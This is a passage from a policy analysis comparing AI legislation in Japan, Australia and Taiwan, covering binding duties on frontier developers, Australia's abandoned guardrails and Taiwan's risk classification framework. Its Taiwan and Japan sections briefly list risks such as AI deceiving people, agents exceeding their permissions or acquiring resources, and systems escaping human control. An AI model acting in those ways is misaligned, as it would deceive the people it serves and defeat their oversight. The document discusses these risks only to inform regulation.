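Under other laws, the police could investigate computer crimes, though these usually require intent, and patients could sue for damages. But the government would not learn from either what the developer knew before release. If officials had already designated the company under the 2024 draft, they could have inspected it, demanded a report and sought a penalty.

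Article 16 specifically mentions cases in which an infringement has occurred, so if hospital staff stopped the agent in time, the near miss would have to fit under the article's general reference to other research and studies. The study group had wanted the government to establish the facts both when serious harm occurred and when it was likely.

A serious enough incident could lead to a new law. Under Article 10, the government must take the legislative measures needed for its AI policies, and a supplementary clause requires it to review the act as circumstances change.

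### Low adoption and the "most AI-friendly country"

The government's main argument for the act was that Japan had fallen behind in AI investment and use. The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the bill puts private AI investment in 2023 at about $0.7 billion in Japan, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. In the surveys it cites, 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. The surveys also found that 47% of companies in Japan used it at work, compared with 85% in the United States and 84% in China.

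These figures explain why Japan wanted a promotion act, but they are a poor reason to leave frontier developers without duties, because a rule that made OpenAI test its models would cost a Japanese manufacturer almost nothing. The figures might even support such a rule. The Cabinet Office believed that anxiety was keeping people away from AI, and cited a poll in which about 80% of people who had used it felt more hope than worry, while about 70% of those who hadn't used it felt more worry than hope. The poll can't show whether the attitudes or the use came first, since people who already like the technology are more likely to try it. But if officials were right that reassurance increases use, visible safety duties on the biggest developers could have provided some reassurance.

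Ministers also wanted Japan to become the world's most AI-friendly country. Taira, whose project team had produced the binding draft a year earlier, was digital minister by February 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of that month's meeting on the interim report, he called this position unshakeable and described it as minimising risks while maximising benefits. The position was compatible with both the binding draft and the promotion act, so it doesn't explain the choice between them.

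### What the public wanted

The study group cited a 2023 KPMG survey of 17,193 people, about 1,000 in each of 17 countries. In Japan, 77% of respondents thought AI needed regulation. This was around the middle of the 17 countries but higher than in the United States (67%), Germany (65%) or China (56%). Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules and laws were enough to keep AI use safe, the lowest share of any country. In a separate survey of 4,000 people, 66% asked the government for stronger legal measures against AI misuse and crime, the most common request.

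The government cited the 77% figure in its case for a bill that regulates almost nobody. The surveys don't show that people wanted a mandatory framework. Someone who asks for tougher laws against AI crime may be thinking of voice-cloning fraud, which a government could address by prosecuting the fraudsters. But the results are evidence against the idea that Japan chose soft law because the public trusted existing rules.

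### Existing laws and the gap officials found

The government responded to public anxiety by saying that existing laws already covered much of the problem. The study group listed cases in which people had used AI to break ordinary criminal law, by putting celebrities' faces on sexual videos, writing a computer virus and inventing a female persona to get money by fraud. Ministries would continue to regulate medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services under the laws for those sectors.

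The group also matched each type of AI risk with the laws that apply to it, but some risks had few or no matching laws. It listed only Japan's basic act on suicide prevention for cases where a person becomes absorbed in conversations with an AI and dies by suicide. It wrote "none" for the possibility that humans lose control of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most tasks as well as people. It left the use of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for the ministries responsible for national security to study further.

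California's law covers those risks. Japan's existing-law approach was therefore strongest on everyday harms and weakest on catastrophic ones. The government's advisers had recorded part of this gap before the bill reached parliament, but they thought it could wait. They wrote that the government should consider new arrangements if new risks appeared that existing ones could not handle.

### Guidance backed by reputation

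In the Japanese practice of administrative guidance, officials press a company to do something without legally ordering it to, relying on its wish to stay on good terms with them. The AI Promotion Act gives that practice a statutory basis for AI. The study group thought that writing a responsibility into law could influence companies even without penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that being named as an irresponsible operator could be a powerful deterrent in Japan, where businesses value their reputations highly.

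This is probably true of a Japanese bank, which deals with its regulator constantly and can't move elsewhere. It may also be true of Google or Microsoft, which have large businesses in Japan to protect. It is doubtful for a foreign developer that has no Japanese office and offers its model over the internet. The study group recognised that officials would struggle to get some foreign companies to cooperate, and recommended rules that clearly covered them. The act applied the duty to cooperate to everyone but gave officials no way to enforce it. That leaves Japan exposed to the first scenario in the 2024 draft.

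Japan already had a precedent for supervising big technology companies by statute. Tonomura and colleagues modelled their supervision scheme on an existing Japanese law for large digital platforms, which combined reports by designated companies with government review. Japan was familiar with both statutory supervision and guidance, and in 2025 it chose guidance, the lighter of the two.

### The vote and the critics

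The bill passed with little opposition. In April 2025 it cleared the lower house's Cabinet Committee with votes from the governing parties and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin. *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), published by the Communist Party outlet Japan Press Weekly, reports that the Communists and the left-wing party Reiwa voted against it. The Communist lawmaker Tetsuya Shiokawa wanted a ban on military uses of AI, which is a different demand from binding duties on frontier developers.

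The House of Representatives Cabinet Committee attached a non-binding resolution, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議* (2025), to the bill. The committee asked the government to promote research on alignment (making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes) and to strengthen action against deepfake pornography, especially of children. It also asked the government to give full weight to the benefits of AI adoption as well as to minimising risk. An upper house resolution with the same title repeated the requests on alignment and adoption.

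The most practical criticism of the act is that it works only on companies willing to cooperate. The government replied that the law could change once experience showed a need, and that regulating too early might do lasting damage to Japanese competitiveness. The LDP itself accepted the criticism fairly quickly. By April 2026, according to Asia Today, its AI panel was asking the government to consider penalties for businesses that ignore requests for information.

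## Australia proposes mandatory guardrails and drops them, 2023–2025

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and asked the public how to write them into law. Japan's binding draft that year came from volunteers working with the ruling party, not from the government. The Australian guardrails also covered advanced general-purpose models, so Australia was considering duties on frontier developers a year before California enacted its own. The government dropped the guardrails within fifteen months of proposing them.

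### The ten guardrails

The Labor government consulted the public about AI rules in 2023 and set up a temporary group of AI experts the following year. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote a proposals paper with the group's help and published it on 5 September 2024. The paper's proposed duties would have applied to developers and to deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system or offer it to customers.

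Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, launched the paper. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), he said that Australians wanted stronger regulation and businesses wanted clearer rules. He also argued on economic grounds that more people needed to use AI and would do so only if they trusted it.

| Guardrail | What an organisation would have had to do | Closest to |
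|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Set up and publish a process for governing its AI and complying with the rules | Framework mandate |
| 2. Risk management | Identify risks and reduce them | Framework mandate |
| 3. Security and data | Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data | Both |
| 4. Testing | Test models and systems, then monitor them in use | Framework mandate |
| 5. Human oversight | Make sure people can control the system or intervene | Rules on uses |
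| 6. Informing users | Tell people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content | Rules on uses |
| 7. Challenges | Let affected people contest a use or a decision | Rules on uses |
| 8. Supply chain | Share information about data, models and systems with other organisations | Both |
| 9. Records | Keep records that let outsiders check compliance | Both |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Assess and certify that it complies | Both |

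A developer that followed the guardrails on accountability, risk management and testing would have produced something like a safety framework. The conformity assessment was stricter than anything in California's law, which has no certification step. But none of the ten guardrails specifically addressed catastrophic risk or incident reporting to a public authority. Unless regulators added more detailed requirements, a developer might have tested its model thoroughly for bias without testing whether it could help someone build a weapon.

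The guardrails requiring human oversight, notice to users and a way to challenge decisions make sense for a bank whose software rejects loan applications. They would do little about a model that helps someone attack a power grid, because the attacker doesn't want oversight and the victims have no decision to appeal.

### What counted as high-risk

The department proposed principles instead of a fixed list for deciding which uses of AI were high-risk. An organisation would consider how severe and widespread the possible harm could be to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to particular groups, and to society, the economy and the environment. Software that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first would probably count as high-risk, while a spam filter would not. Principles can cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, but they leave a company less sure whether the rules apply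 to it.

The department treated advanced general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, on the grounds that they can do too many things for anyone to foresee all the risks. It mentioned computing power as one possible measure of how advanced a model was but set no threshold, so nobody could tell whether the rules would cover a handful of models or most commercial chatbots. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* raised concerns about the department's definition of general-purpose AI.

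Frontier risks were part of the reasoning. According to *Mandatory Guardrails*, a commentary on the consultation, the department acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm, including as a weapon.

### Three ways to make them law

The department offered three legal routes:

- adding the guardrails to existing regulatory frameworks where needed
- passing a framework law that would adapt existing laws across the economy
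- passing a single AI law for the whole economy, such as an Australian AI Act

The choice mattered a lot for frontier developers. Under the first route, the medicines regulator could have added guardrails to its rules for medical software, and the financial regulators could have done the same for banks. But no regulator was responsible for companies that train general-purpose models, so the guardrails might not have applied to them at all. An AI Act could have covered them directly, but with more overlap with other laws.

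### The Voluntary AI Safety Standard

On the same day, the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, also with ten guardrails. The first nine closely matched the mandatory ones, but the tenth was to consult the people affected by an organisation's AI rather than to carry out a conformity assessment.

The standard took effect immediately, and Husic presented it as a way for businesses to prepare for the mandatory rules. The department based it on an international standard for managing AI and on the American NIST risk framework, so a multinational that already followed either would have had little new to do. Officials later condensed it into six practices in the *Guidance for AI Adoption*. When the government dropped the mandatory version, companies were left with non-binding guidance much like Singapore's.

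### From Husic to Ayres

Consultation closed on 4 October 2024. The lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) reported in *Taking responsibility* that the government had published 275 submissions by the middle of that month. They also noted that the government had recognised that the existing regulatory system was not fit to handle the distinct risks of AI. In their submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government on this point.

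The change of policy had several possible, overlapping causes. In December 2024, Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, for reforms that would raise productivity, including through digital technology. Husic left the ministry in May 2025, after Labor won re-election and its factions redistributed ministerial posts, and Tim Ayres replaced him. The guardrails lost their main sponsor, but given the factions' role, his removal is not good evidence that the government had already turned against them.

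In August the commission advised a pause, and in December the government published a plan without the guardrails. American trade pressure may also have played a part. *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026) describes the government's public stance on AI as moving from notably cautious to forward-leaning in about two years.

### The advice to pause

The Productivity Commission's interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), recommended that the government stop work on the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. Each agency would look at how people use AI in its field, how much extra risk this creates, and whether current rules could handle it. If they could not, the government should first try to amend them, then consider new rules that apply to any technology. It should write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

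The Productivity Commission finished its final report on 10 December 2025, after the National AI Plan was released, so only its interim report could have influenced the plan. In the final report, the commission calls the guardrails the government's "previous proposal" and gives three objections to making them mandatory.

First, the proposed guardrails applied to every high-risk use, even where existing law already dealt with it. This is the commission's best argument, although it is mainly an objection to a single AI law. The department's first option, adding guardrails only where needed, would have avoided much of the duplication.

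The commission also objected that, with no threshold set for general-purpose models, the guardrails could cover ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The missing threshold was a defect, but any framework mandate would have to cover the companies behind those chatbots because they are frontier developers.

Its third objection was that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and risk management, and so did not directly prevent harm. The same is true of every framework mandate. Regulating processes is a strength when the risk is a catastrophe, because a penalty afterwards comes too late and no company could pay for the damage.

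The commission accepted this kind of reasoning for cars. It noted that Australia requires vehicle models to meet design rules before anyone can import them, because a general safety rule would not be enough. It did not explain why an imported AI model with dangerous capabilities should be treated differently.

### Business, unions and safety groups

Businesses and industry groups generally wanted the government to finish its legal reviews before making anything mandatory. They included the Business Council of Australia, the Tech Council, Amazon and National Australia Bank. The Australian Information Industry Association said legal uncertainty had created a "wait-and-see" effect that discouraged investment. MYOB, an accounting software company, asked what the status and timing of the guardrails were, who in the supply chain would be liable and what counted as high-risk.

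Complaints like MYOB's were about not knowing the rules, and the government could have answered them either by passing a clear law or by dropping the idea. The commission thought a new law would create more uncertainty, because courts would have to interpret it and it might overlap with other laws. But it admitted that it was hard to know how much these worries had reduced investment.

The Australian Council of Trade Unions, child-safety organisations and groups concerned with catastrophic risk, such as Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia, disagreed with the commission's approach. Many on this side argued that AI was developing too fast for the community to wait for dedicated legislation, but their concerns were quite different. Unions wanted employers to consult workers before introducing AI, while Good Ancestors had warned that AI could make terrorist attacks easier. *Submission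 to the Productivity Commission Interim Report on Harnessing Data* (2025), from the media and arts union MEAA, also disputed the assumption that higher productivity automatically raises wages.

The Human Technology Institute, a university research centre, suggested as a compromise that the government quickly review existing laws while it continued to work on the guardrails. The commission replied that officials needed the results of the reviews to design the guardrails properly. This makes sense for hiring or health care, which many existing laws cover. Far fewer covered frontier developers, so a review of those laws could have been quite short.

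The government could also have split the package, keeping rules for the most capable models and leaving everyday uses to existing law. Most of the objections about cost and duplication concerned everyday uses. But the department had put both sets of rules into one proposal, and the government dropped them together.

### The A$116 billion estimate

In announcing its interim report, the Productivity Commission forecast that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to Australian economic activity over the next decade. The same announcement included a warning that economy-wide AI rules could make Australia "fall behind the curve", so a reader could easily take the A$116 billion as the amount the guardrails would cost.

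The commission calculated it with a standard formula in which the productivity gain across the economy equals the share of activity that AI affects, multiplied by the average gain in that activity. The economist Daron Acemoglu had used this formula to forecast a gain of only 0.53% for the United States over ten years, from 4.6% of activity and an average gain of 11.5%. The commission thought both inputs were too low and worked out its own:

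1. AI could help with 20% of tasks, as Acemoglu assumed, and using it would be profitable for 70% of those, giving 14% of activity. Acemoglu had put the profitable share at 23%. The commission's 70% is the midpoint between 50% for systems that firms build themselves and 90% for ready-made products.
2. AI would save 21.5% of the labour in those tasks. In half of them it would save only labour, which accounts for 53% of income, so the gain would be 11.4%. In the other half it would also save equipment and office space, for a gain of 21.5%. The average is 16.4%.
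3. Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a 2.3% rise in multifactor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.
4. Dividing 2.3% by labour's 53% share gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity.
5. Applied to Australia's 2023–24 GDP of A$2.67 trillion, 4.3% is about A$116 billion, or A$4,300 per person.

"Over the next decade" makes this sound like a ten-year total. The calculation gives how much higher one year's output would be once the gains had arrived, in an economy the size of Australia's in 2023–24.

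The result depends heavily on the first two steps. Acemoglu's 0.53% would give about A$27 billion. The studies the commission reviewed ranged from 0.5% to 13%, which would give about A$25 billion to A$655 billion. The commission chose 2.3%, near the bottom of that range, and stressed the uncertainty. If anything, 2.3% is probably too low, because most of the evidence on individual tasks came from early models.

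The calculation does not include the effects of regulation. The commission stated in an appendix that it could not estimate the effects of AI reforms directly. To estimate the cost of the guardrails, it would have needed to compare an economy that had them with one that didn't. In its model, each percentage-point reduction in the 70% adoption rate would cost about A$1.7 billion a year, so a rule that discouraged many businesses from using AI could be expensive. But the commission didn't estimate how much the guardrails would reduce adoption. As in Japan, requiring a few foreign developers to test their models would probably have little effect on businesses that only use AI.

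The commission's closest evidence on the cost of regulation came from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. It cited studies finding that technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States after the law, and that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market. These findings are a good reason for caution about rules that apply to many ordinary businesses, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of a framework mandate.

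Husic had used a similar forecast to support the opposite policy. When he launched the guardrails, he cited a Tech Council estimate that generative AI could add between A$45 billion and A$115 billion a year by 2030, and argued that clear rules would help businesses seize the opportunity. The two sides disagreed about how rules would affect adoption, which neither forecast measured.

### What the National AI Plan did with the guardrails

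The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, wrote that the plan confirmed Australia would not implement the mandatory guardrails, and called this a "major reversal". The law firm MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, also wrote that Australia would not mandate them. The Productivity Commission wrote more mildly that the government had "moved away" from its proposal.

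The Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not mention the guardrails in the plan's chapter on regulation, either to reject them or to announce a pause. It describes existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for its own field. "Dropped" fairly describes the effect, because the chapter contains no bill, consultation or timetable for making the guardrails law.

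The silence left the government room to change course. In the chapter, the government promises that if more regulation proves necessary to deal with bad actors or broader harms, it "will not hesitate to intervene". The commission welcomed the plan but thought an explicit commitment to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort would make it clearer. Eleven months later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced new "mandatory" safeguards, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

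The plan lists work on particular harms, including possible restrictions on apps that create fake nude images, changes to privacy law and reviews of AI in health care. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, criticised the plan, saying Australians deserved "real protections, not glib assurances", according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

### Testing the claim that existing laws suffice

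In 2024 the government thought its existing regulatory system was not fit for purpose, but by the end of 2025 it called the same system robust. It had some new evidence from completed reviews, which found that consumer and medical device laws mostly worked for AI, but this evidence covered only some fields.

Relying on existing law works well for software that looks for cancer in medical scans. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, already supervises such software as a medical device. In its own review, the regulator found close parallels in its existing rules for all ten proposed guardrails. A separate AI law might have required companies to prove the same things twice, with no benefit to patients.

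Now suppose a foreign developer releases a general-purpose model in Australia that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer never tested for that ability. The medicines regulator has no role, because the model isn't a medical device. Police could charge someone who used it to plan an attack. Consumer law protects people who buy faulty products, but this model gives its user what they asked for, and the victims never bought it. The victims might sue the developer for negligence, but only after an attack, and probably in a foreign court.

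The plan does address this kind of danger through government measures. The Department of Home Affairs coordinates a group on synthetic biology and AI, and the government would use its existing crisis arrangements for a major AI incident. Neither measure requires the developer to test the model or disclose the results.

Legal reviews by individual agencies could easily miss this gap. The health department will look for problems in health care and the Treasury for problems in consumer law, but no single department is responsible for general-purpose models. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* makes a related criticism, calling the reliance on older laws "a structural gamble" because some risks affect privacy, employment, competition and national security at once.

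### The AI Safety Institute

The government's main response to this problem was a new AI Safety Institute, which gave at least one public body responsibility for looking at frontier models as a whole. It announced the institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, to start work in 2026. The institute would examine both "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, and "downstream" harms to people from its use. It would test models, publish research, work with similar institutes abroad, and advise ministers and regulators. Regulators would report gaps in the law to it.

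The AI Safety Institute's powers were unclear at first. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised that it would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounded like enforcement. The plan described this role as giving independent advice to existing regulators, who would enforce the law.

The plan gives the institute no power to demand a model before release, see a developer's internal tests or delay a launch. It can test models that are publicly available, and others if developers agree. If it found that the pathogen model was dangerous, it could warn ministers, ask the developer to fix it and tell regulators, though regulators might have no law to use. Its findings could also help the government decide whether it needed new rules.

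### Public opinion

Australians were wary of AI. Stanford University's AI Index, which the commission cited, placed Australia with the United States, Germany and Britain among the countries least optimistic about AI. Middleton reports that research consistently finds most Australians do not trust it. Husic had said publicly that the 2023 consultation showed demand for stronger regulation, though people who respond to a consultation tend to have stronger views than everyone else.

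This shows that a lack of public concern about AI was not why the government dropped the ten guardrails. It does not measure support for the guardrails, let alone for duties on frontier developers.

Husic and the plan both argued that people must trust AI before the country can benefit from it. The evidence for this is mixed. In an Ipsos survey of about 21,000 adults in 21 countries, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, slightly above the average of 48%. Distrust had apparently not stopped individuals from using it. Australian businesses were slower to adopt AI than foreign ones, but the commission thought this might partly reflect Australia's generally low rate of business investment.

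## Taiwan's basic act puts duties on ministries, 2024–2026

Taiwan's legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, three weeks after Australia published the plan that left out its mandatory guardrails. Taiwan had fewer mandatory rules to drop, because from the first government draft in July 2024 its law mainly set out duties for the government itself. Much of the debate was about which part of the government should carry them out.

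### From the science council to the digital ministry

Legislators had proposed AI laws since 2019, but the government began drafting its own only in 2024. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body that funds research, published 18 draft articles on 15 July that year. Under the draft, the government was to promote AI research and offer rewards or tax breaks, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024). It was also to set up labelling, disclosure and accountability mechanisms for AI applications, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rolls out draft artificial intelligence law* (2024). The public had 60 days to comment.

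NSTC sent its draft to the cabinet in October 2024, and it seemed a bill might reach the legislature by the end of the year. Chuang, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act set for 2025*, counted three or four competing versions already in the legislature. The cabinet took another ten months, partly because it transferred the draft to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) in February 2025. Chang, who teaches law and used to work at Taiwan's intellectual property office, explains in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (2026) that the cabinet thought the bill raised questions of national security and high-risk AI, and MODA already handled AI risk management and data governance.

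The cabinet adopted its bill on 28 August 2025, while the parties were still divided over the legislators' versions. K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025) describes the bill as a slightly revised version of the 2024 draft and lists a research exemption among the changes. The final act kept the limits on that exemption. The cabinet said it would not create a new agency to regulate AI. Instead, MODA would coordinate the other ministries and write rules to restrict or ban harmful applications, including those that threatened national security.

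### What the opposition changed

The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held the presidency and the cabinet but not a majority in the legislature, so two opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), could rewrite the bill. Ko Ju-chun, a KMT legislator, led the push for a law, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025).

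The opposition named NSTC as the central authority for AI. DPP legislators objected that basic acts traditionally don't name one, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). NSTC was therefore put in charge of the law ten months after it lost responsibility for the draft, while MODA kept the job of classifying risks.

Opposition legislators also wanted a national strategy committee under the premier, and the legislature created one despite the cabinet's reluctance. The cabinet had argued that existing meetings between ministries could deal with an AI emergency. It already ran a digital policy conference with separate groups for AI law, personal data, data sharing and online platforms.

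Their third change made the law more favourable to new technology. Under Ko's bill, which 36 colleagues joined, officials should give priority to protecting the supply of new technologies and services when rules conflicted. The final Article 11 is slightly softer and gives priority to "promoting" them as long as this respects the act's principles. Safety is one of those principles, so a ministry could still block a dangerous product, but the article favours release in doubtful cases.

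Opposition control of the legislature therefore gave Taiwan more institutions and a stronger preference for innovation, but no duties on frontier developers. The TPP had proposed an AI law that went a bit further, calling for developers to disclose relevant information and make their systems more traceable, but the legislature did not adopt that provision. President Lai Ching-te promulgated the act on 14 January 2026, and it took effect the same day.

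### Whom the 20 articles bind

The act puts nearly all its duties on public bodies.

| Articles | Subject | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Purpose and definition of AI | Nobody |
| 2 and 6 | NSTC's role and the strategy committee | Cabinet, NSTC, ministries and local governments |
| 4 | Seven principles | Government, when it promotes AI |
| 5 and 16 | Preventing harm, classifying risks and labelling high-risk AI | MODA and sector ministries; companies whose products need labels |
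| 7 to 15 | Education, budgets, subsidies, experiments, data, privacy and workers | Government |
| 17 | Liability and compensation for high-risk AI | Government |
| 18 and 19 | Reviewing laws and assessing the government's own use of AI | All levels of government |
| 20 | Start date | Nobody |

The act's seven principles guide the government's promotion of AI: sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability. A developer that trains an opaque and insecure model does not violate the act, although it might violate another law.

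The premier chairs the strategy committee, whose members include experts, industry and civil society representatives, ministers and heads of local government. The committee must meet at least once a year and call an extra meeting in an emergency. It coordinates and supervises AI policy across the government and sets national guidelines for AI development. The act gives it no powers over companies.

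Labelling comes closest to a direct duty on business. If a sector ministry, after consulting MODA, decides that an AI product or system is a high-risk application, the product must carry a clear warning or instructions for caution. The act has no fine for a missing label. A warning is also a weak safeguard against misuse, since a label saying that a model is good at cyberattacks would presumably attract someone planning one.

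Article 17 requires the government to clarify who is liable for high-risk AI and to create remedies, compensation or insurance. It exempts research and development before actual use. The exemption ends when a developer tests the system in a real environment or uses the research to offer a product or service. This sensibly protects university research, but a framework mandate largely concerns what happens before release. California's law also covers a developer's internal use of its models, and it isn't clear whether Taiwan would count that as "actual use".

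The act gives frontier developers no specific duties, such as writing a safety framework, testing models, reporting incidents or registering with NSTC. Even Japan's act obliges businesses to cooperate with government measures, but Taiwan's does not. The law firm Baker McKenzie also finds that the act puts no immediate operational duties on the private sector, but it expects sector regulators to add detailed ones.

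Morrison Foerster's list of Taiwan's AI laws and guidance, which includes the risk framework MODA issued in July 2026, contains no law specifically for frontier developers. The list covers only laws and guidance already issued, so a bill could still be pending. It does include criminal law on sexual deepfakes and on fraud with computer-generated voices or images, which punishes people who misuse the technology.

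### The risk classification framework

MODA published *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), the risk classification framework that Article 16 requires, on 7 July 2026. It applies to civilian uses of AI and leaves military ones to defence law. Ministries must follow it when they write rules for the industries they supervise. Tseng points out in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework* that it does not bind companies, but they will have to follow whatever rules result.

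The framework sorts 20 subcategories of risk into three groups:

- Eight concern flaws in the AI system itself, such as security holes, biased results and dangerous capabilities.
- Six concern what happens after deployment, such as overreliance, deepfake fraud, cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their permissions.
- Six concern society and the environment, such as job losses, concentrated power and information warfare.

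An application in any of these groups can be high-risk, depending on how much harm it could do. Despite its name, the framework does not rank the groups themselves by risk.

Take software that ranks job applicants. The Ministry of Labor would be the natural body to assess it, in four steps.

1. The ministry describes the software, the technology and data behind it, and the people who develop it, use it or are affected by it.
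2. It checks all 20 subcategories. Unfair discrimination clearly applies, and so do privacy and unexplained decisions. Information warfare does not.
3. It asks whether each risk it found could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. It must ignore existing laws and safeguards at this stage, and the possibility of harm is enough. MODA's examples of serious harm include systematic discrimination in recruitment, so the ministry would probably call the software high-risk. If it can't tell yet, it must keep monitoring and assess the software again later.
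4. It rates how well existing measures cover each risk and plans new ones for the gaps. Taiwan's employment laws already apply to hiring, but a rejected applicant may never learn that the software was biased. The ministry might reasonably rate the coverage as partial.

After the high-risk finding, the ministry would have to require a label or warning and settle liability and compensation. Beyond that, it could choose among MODA's options, which range from industry codes, training and advice to stricter measures such as disclosure, review before launch, outside audits and incident records. A ministry should restrict or ban a use if it could cause one of the harms in Article 5, such as injury to life or national security, and current technology can't manage the risk.

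The ministry must also consider what people would lose without the software and record whether a new rule might hold back innovation. It would then need a legal basis for the rule. If employment law doesn't let officials demand an audit from a software company, classifying the software as high-risk won't give them that power, and they may have to ask the legislature for a new law.

This makes the result hard to predict. The education ministry could assess very similar software for university admissions and choose a stricter or looser rule. MODA's method gives ministries a common set of questions, but MODA's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework* leaves final power and responsibility with each ministry.

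### Where a frontier model would fit

MODA's list includes several of the risks in California's law. The entry on dangerous capabilities covers AI that can deceive people, acquire resources on its own or develop new abilities. Examples of serious harm include a system that helps someone obtain information about controlled dangerous substances, an attack that paralyses military or government networks, and an agent that gets into critical infrastructure without permission. By mid-2026, Taiwan's officials had identified these risks in more detail than the advisers behind Japan's act had.

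The procedure fits general-purpose models less well, because each ministry starts with uses of AI in its own industries and the framework does not assign these models to anyone. Australia's agency-by-agency reviews leave the same gap. In Taiwan, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) is the obvious candidate to fill it.

The framework's options for ministries include requiring developers to manage risks, keep technical records and submit to outside audits before a system goes into operation. Backed by a suitable statute, this requirement could grow into something like a framework mandate. But it is only an option for ministries to consider, and they would face the usual difficulty of making foreign developers comply.

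### The impact assessments

When the legislature passed the act, it also asked for assessments, within three months, of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender equality. MODA worked on them with NSTC and the education and health ministries, among others. For the human rights report, *AI應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), MODA collected 38 usable questionnaires from experts and agency representatives, who scored 18 scenarios from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. MODA multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible result was 25.

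| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes cyberattacks easier | 4.67 | 4.10 | 19.11 |
| AI generates illegal or harmful content | 4.39 | 4.32 | 18.96 |
| Deepfakes impersonate people | 4.55 | 4.09 | 18.60 |
| AI can manipulate or deceive | 4.14 | 3.67 | 15.19 |
| AI infringes intellectual property | 3.97 | 3.37 | 13.39 |

The first three scored highest and the last scored lowest. Central News Agency reported that deepfakes ranked in the top three in all three assessments.

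These scores are a rough guide to what worried a small group of experts in early 2026. MODA acknowledged that it had little time, heard little directly from the people most affected and measured perceptions rather than actual risk. The report also contains at least one mistake. It describes manipulation and deception as one of the few scenarios that scored higher for impact than for likelihood, but in its table the likelihood score is higher.

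The assessment is even less informative about catastrophic risk. In the questionnaire, MODA warned that highly autonomous systems might escape human control, but the accompanying scenario was about algorithms that pursue performance targets, such as faster screening. The answers don't show how the experts would have rated loss of control or AI help with a biological weapon.

Some experts suggested testing for discriminatory effects and simulating risky situations before deployment. MODA recorded these suggestions as a possible direction for study and stated that they were not government policy.

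### Hardware, the "AI island" and no new regulator

Taiwan has strong economic reasons to promote AI, because its companies already make the chips and the government wants them to earn more from software and services. MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* presents the act as part of a move beyond Taiwan's semiconductor advantage towards combining hardware and software. Ko made a similar case from the opposition, arguing that today's AI would be impossible without Taiwan's chips and engineers.

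As in Japan, this explains the subsidies better than it explains the lack of duties on developers, since OpenAI would need about as many chips whether or not Taiwan imposed them. Taiwan's control of the chip supply might even give it some leverage over developers that Singapore lacks, but using that leverage would be risky because Taiwan depends on the United States for security and trade.

President Lai had also promised to turn Taiwan into an "AI island", and TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025) lists this among the aims of the cabinet's bill. A programme of ten AI infrastructure projects made the bill somewhat more urgent. Before the cabinet adopted it, Ko told the digital minister that the projects needed the act as their legal foundation, according to the news site 鉅亨網. MODA hoped to get NT$16 billion over four years for the two projects it led. Both main parties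 wanted a law soon, and they could agree on principles and funding more easily than on penalties for foreign companies.

Ministries were also under pressure to promote AI faster. The Control Yuan, the state's watchdog over public bodies, investigated official support for Taiwanese language models after a local research model went offline in 2023 over controversial answers. It found that TAIDE, a government-backed model, had only 58 public-sector datasets to train on, and that two of them were complete on the government's open data platform. The watchdog blamed MODA for neglecting the problem and the cabinet for poor coordination. A basic act with many data and funding duties was an obvious response for officials who had just received that criticism.

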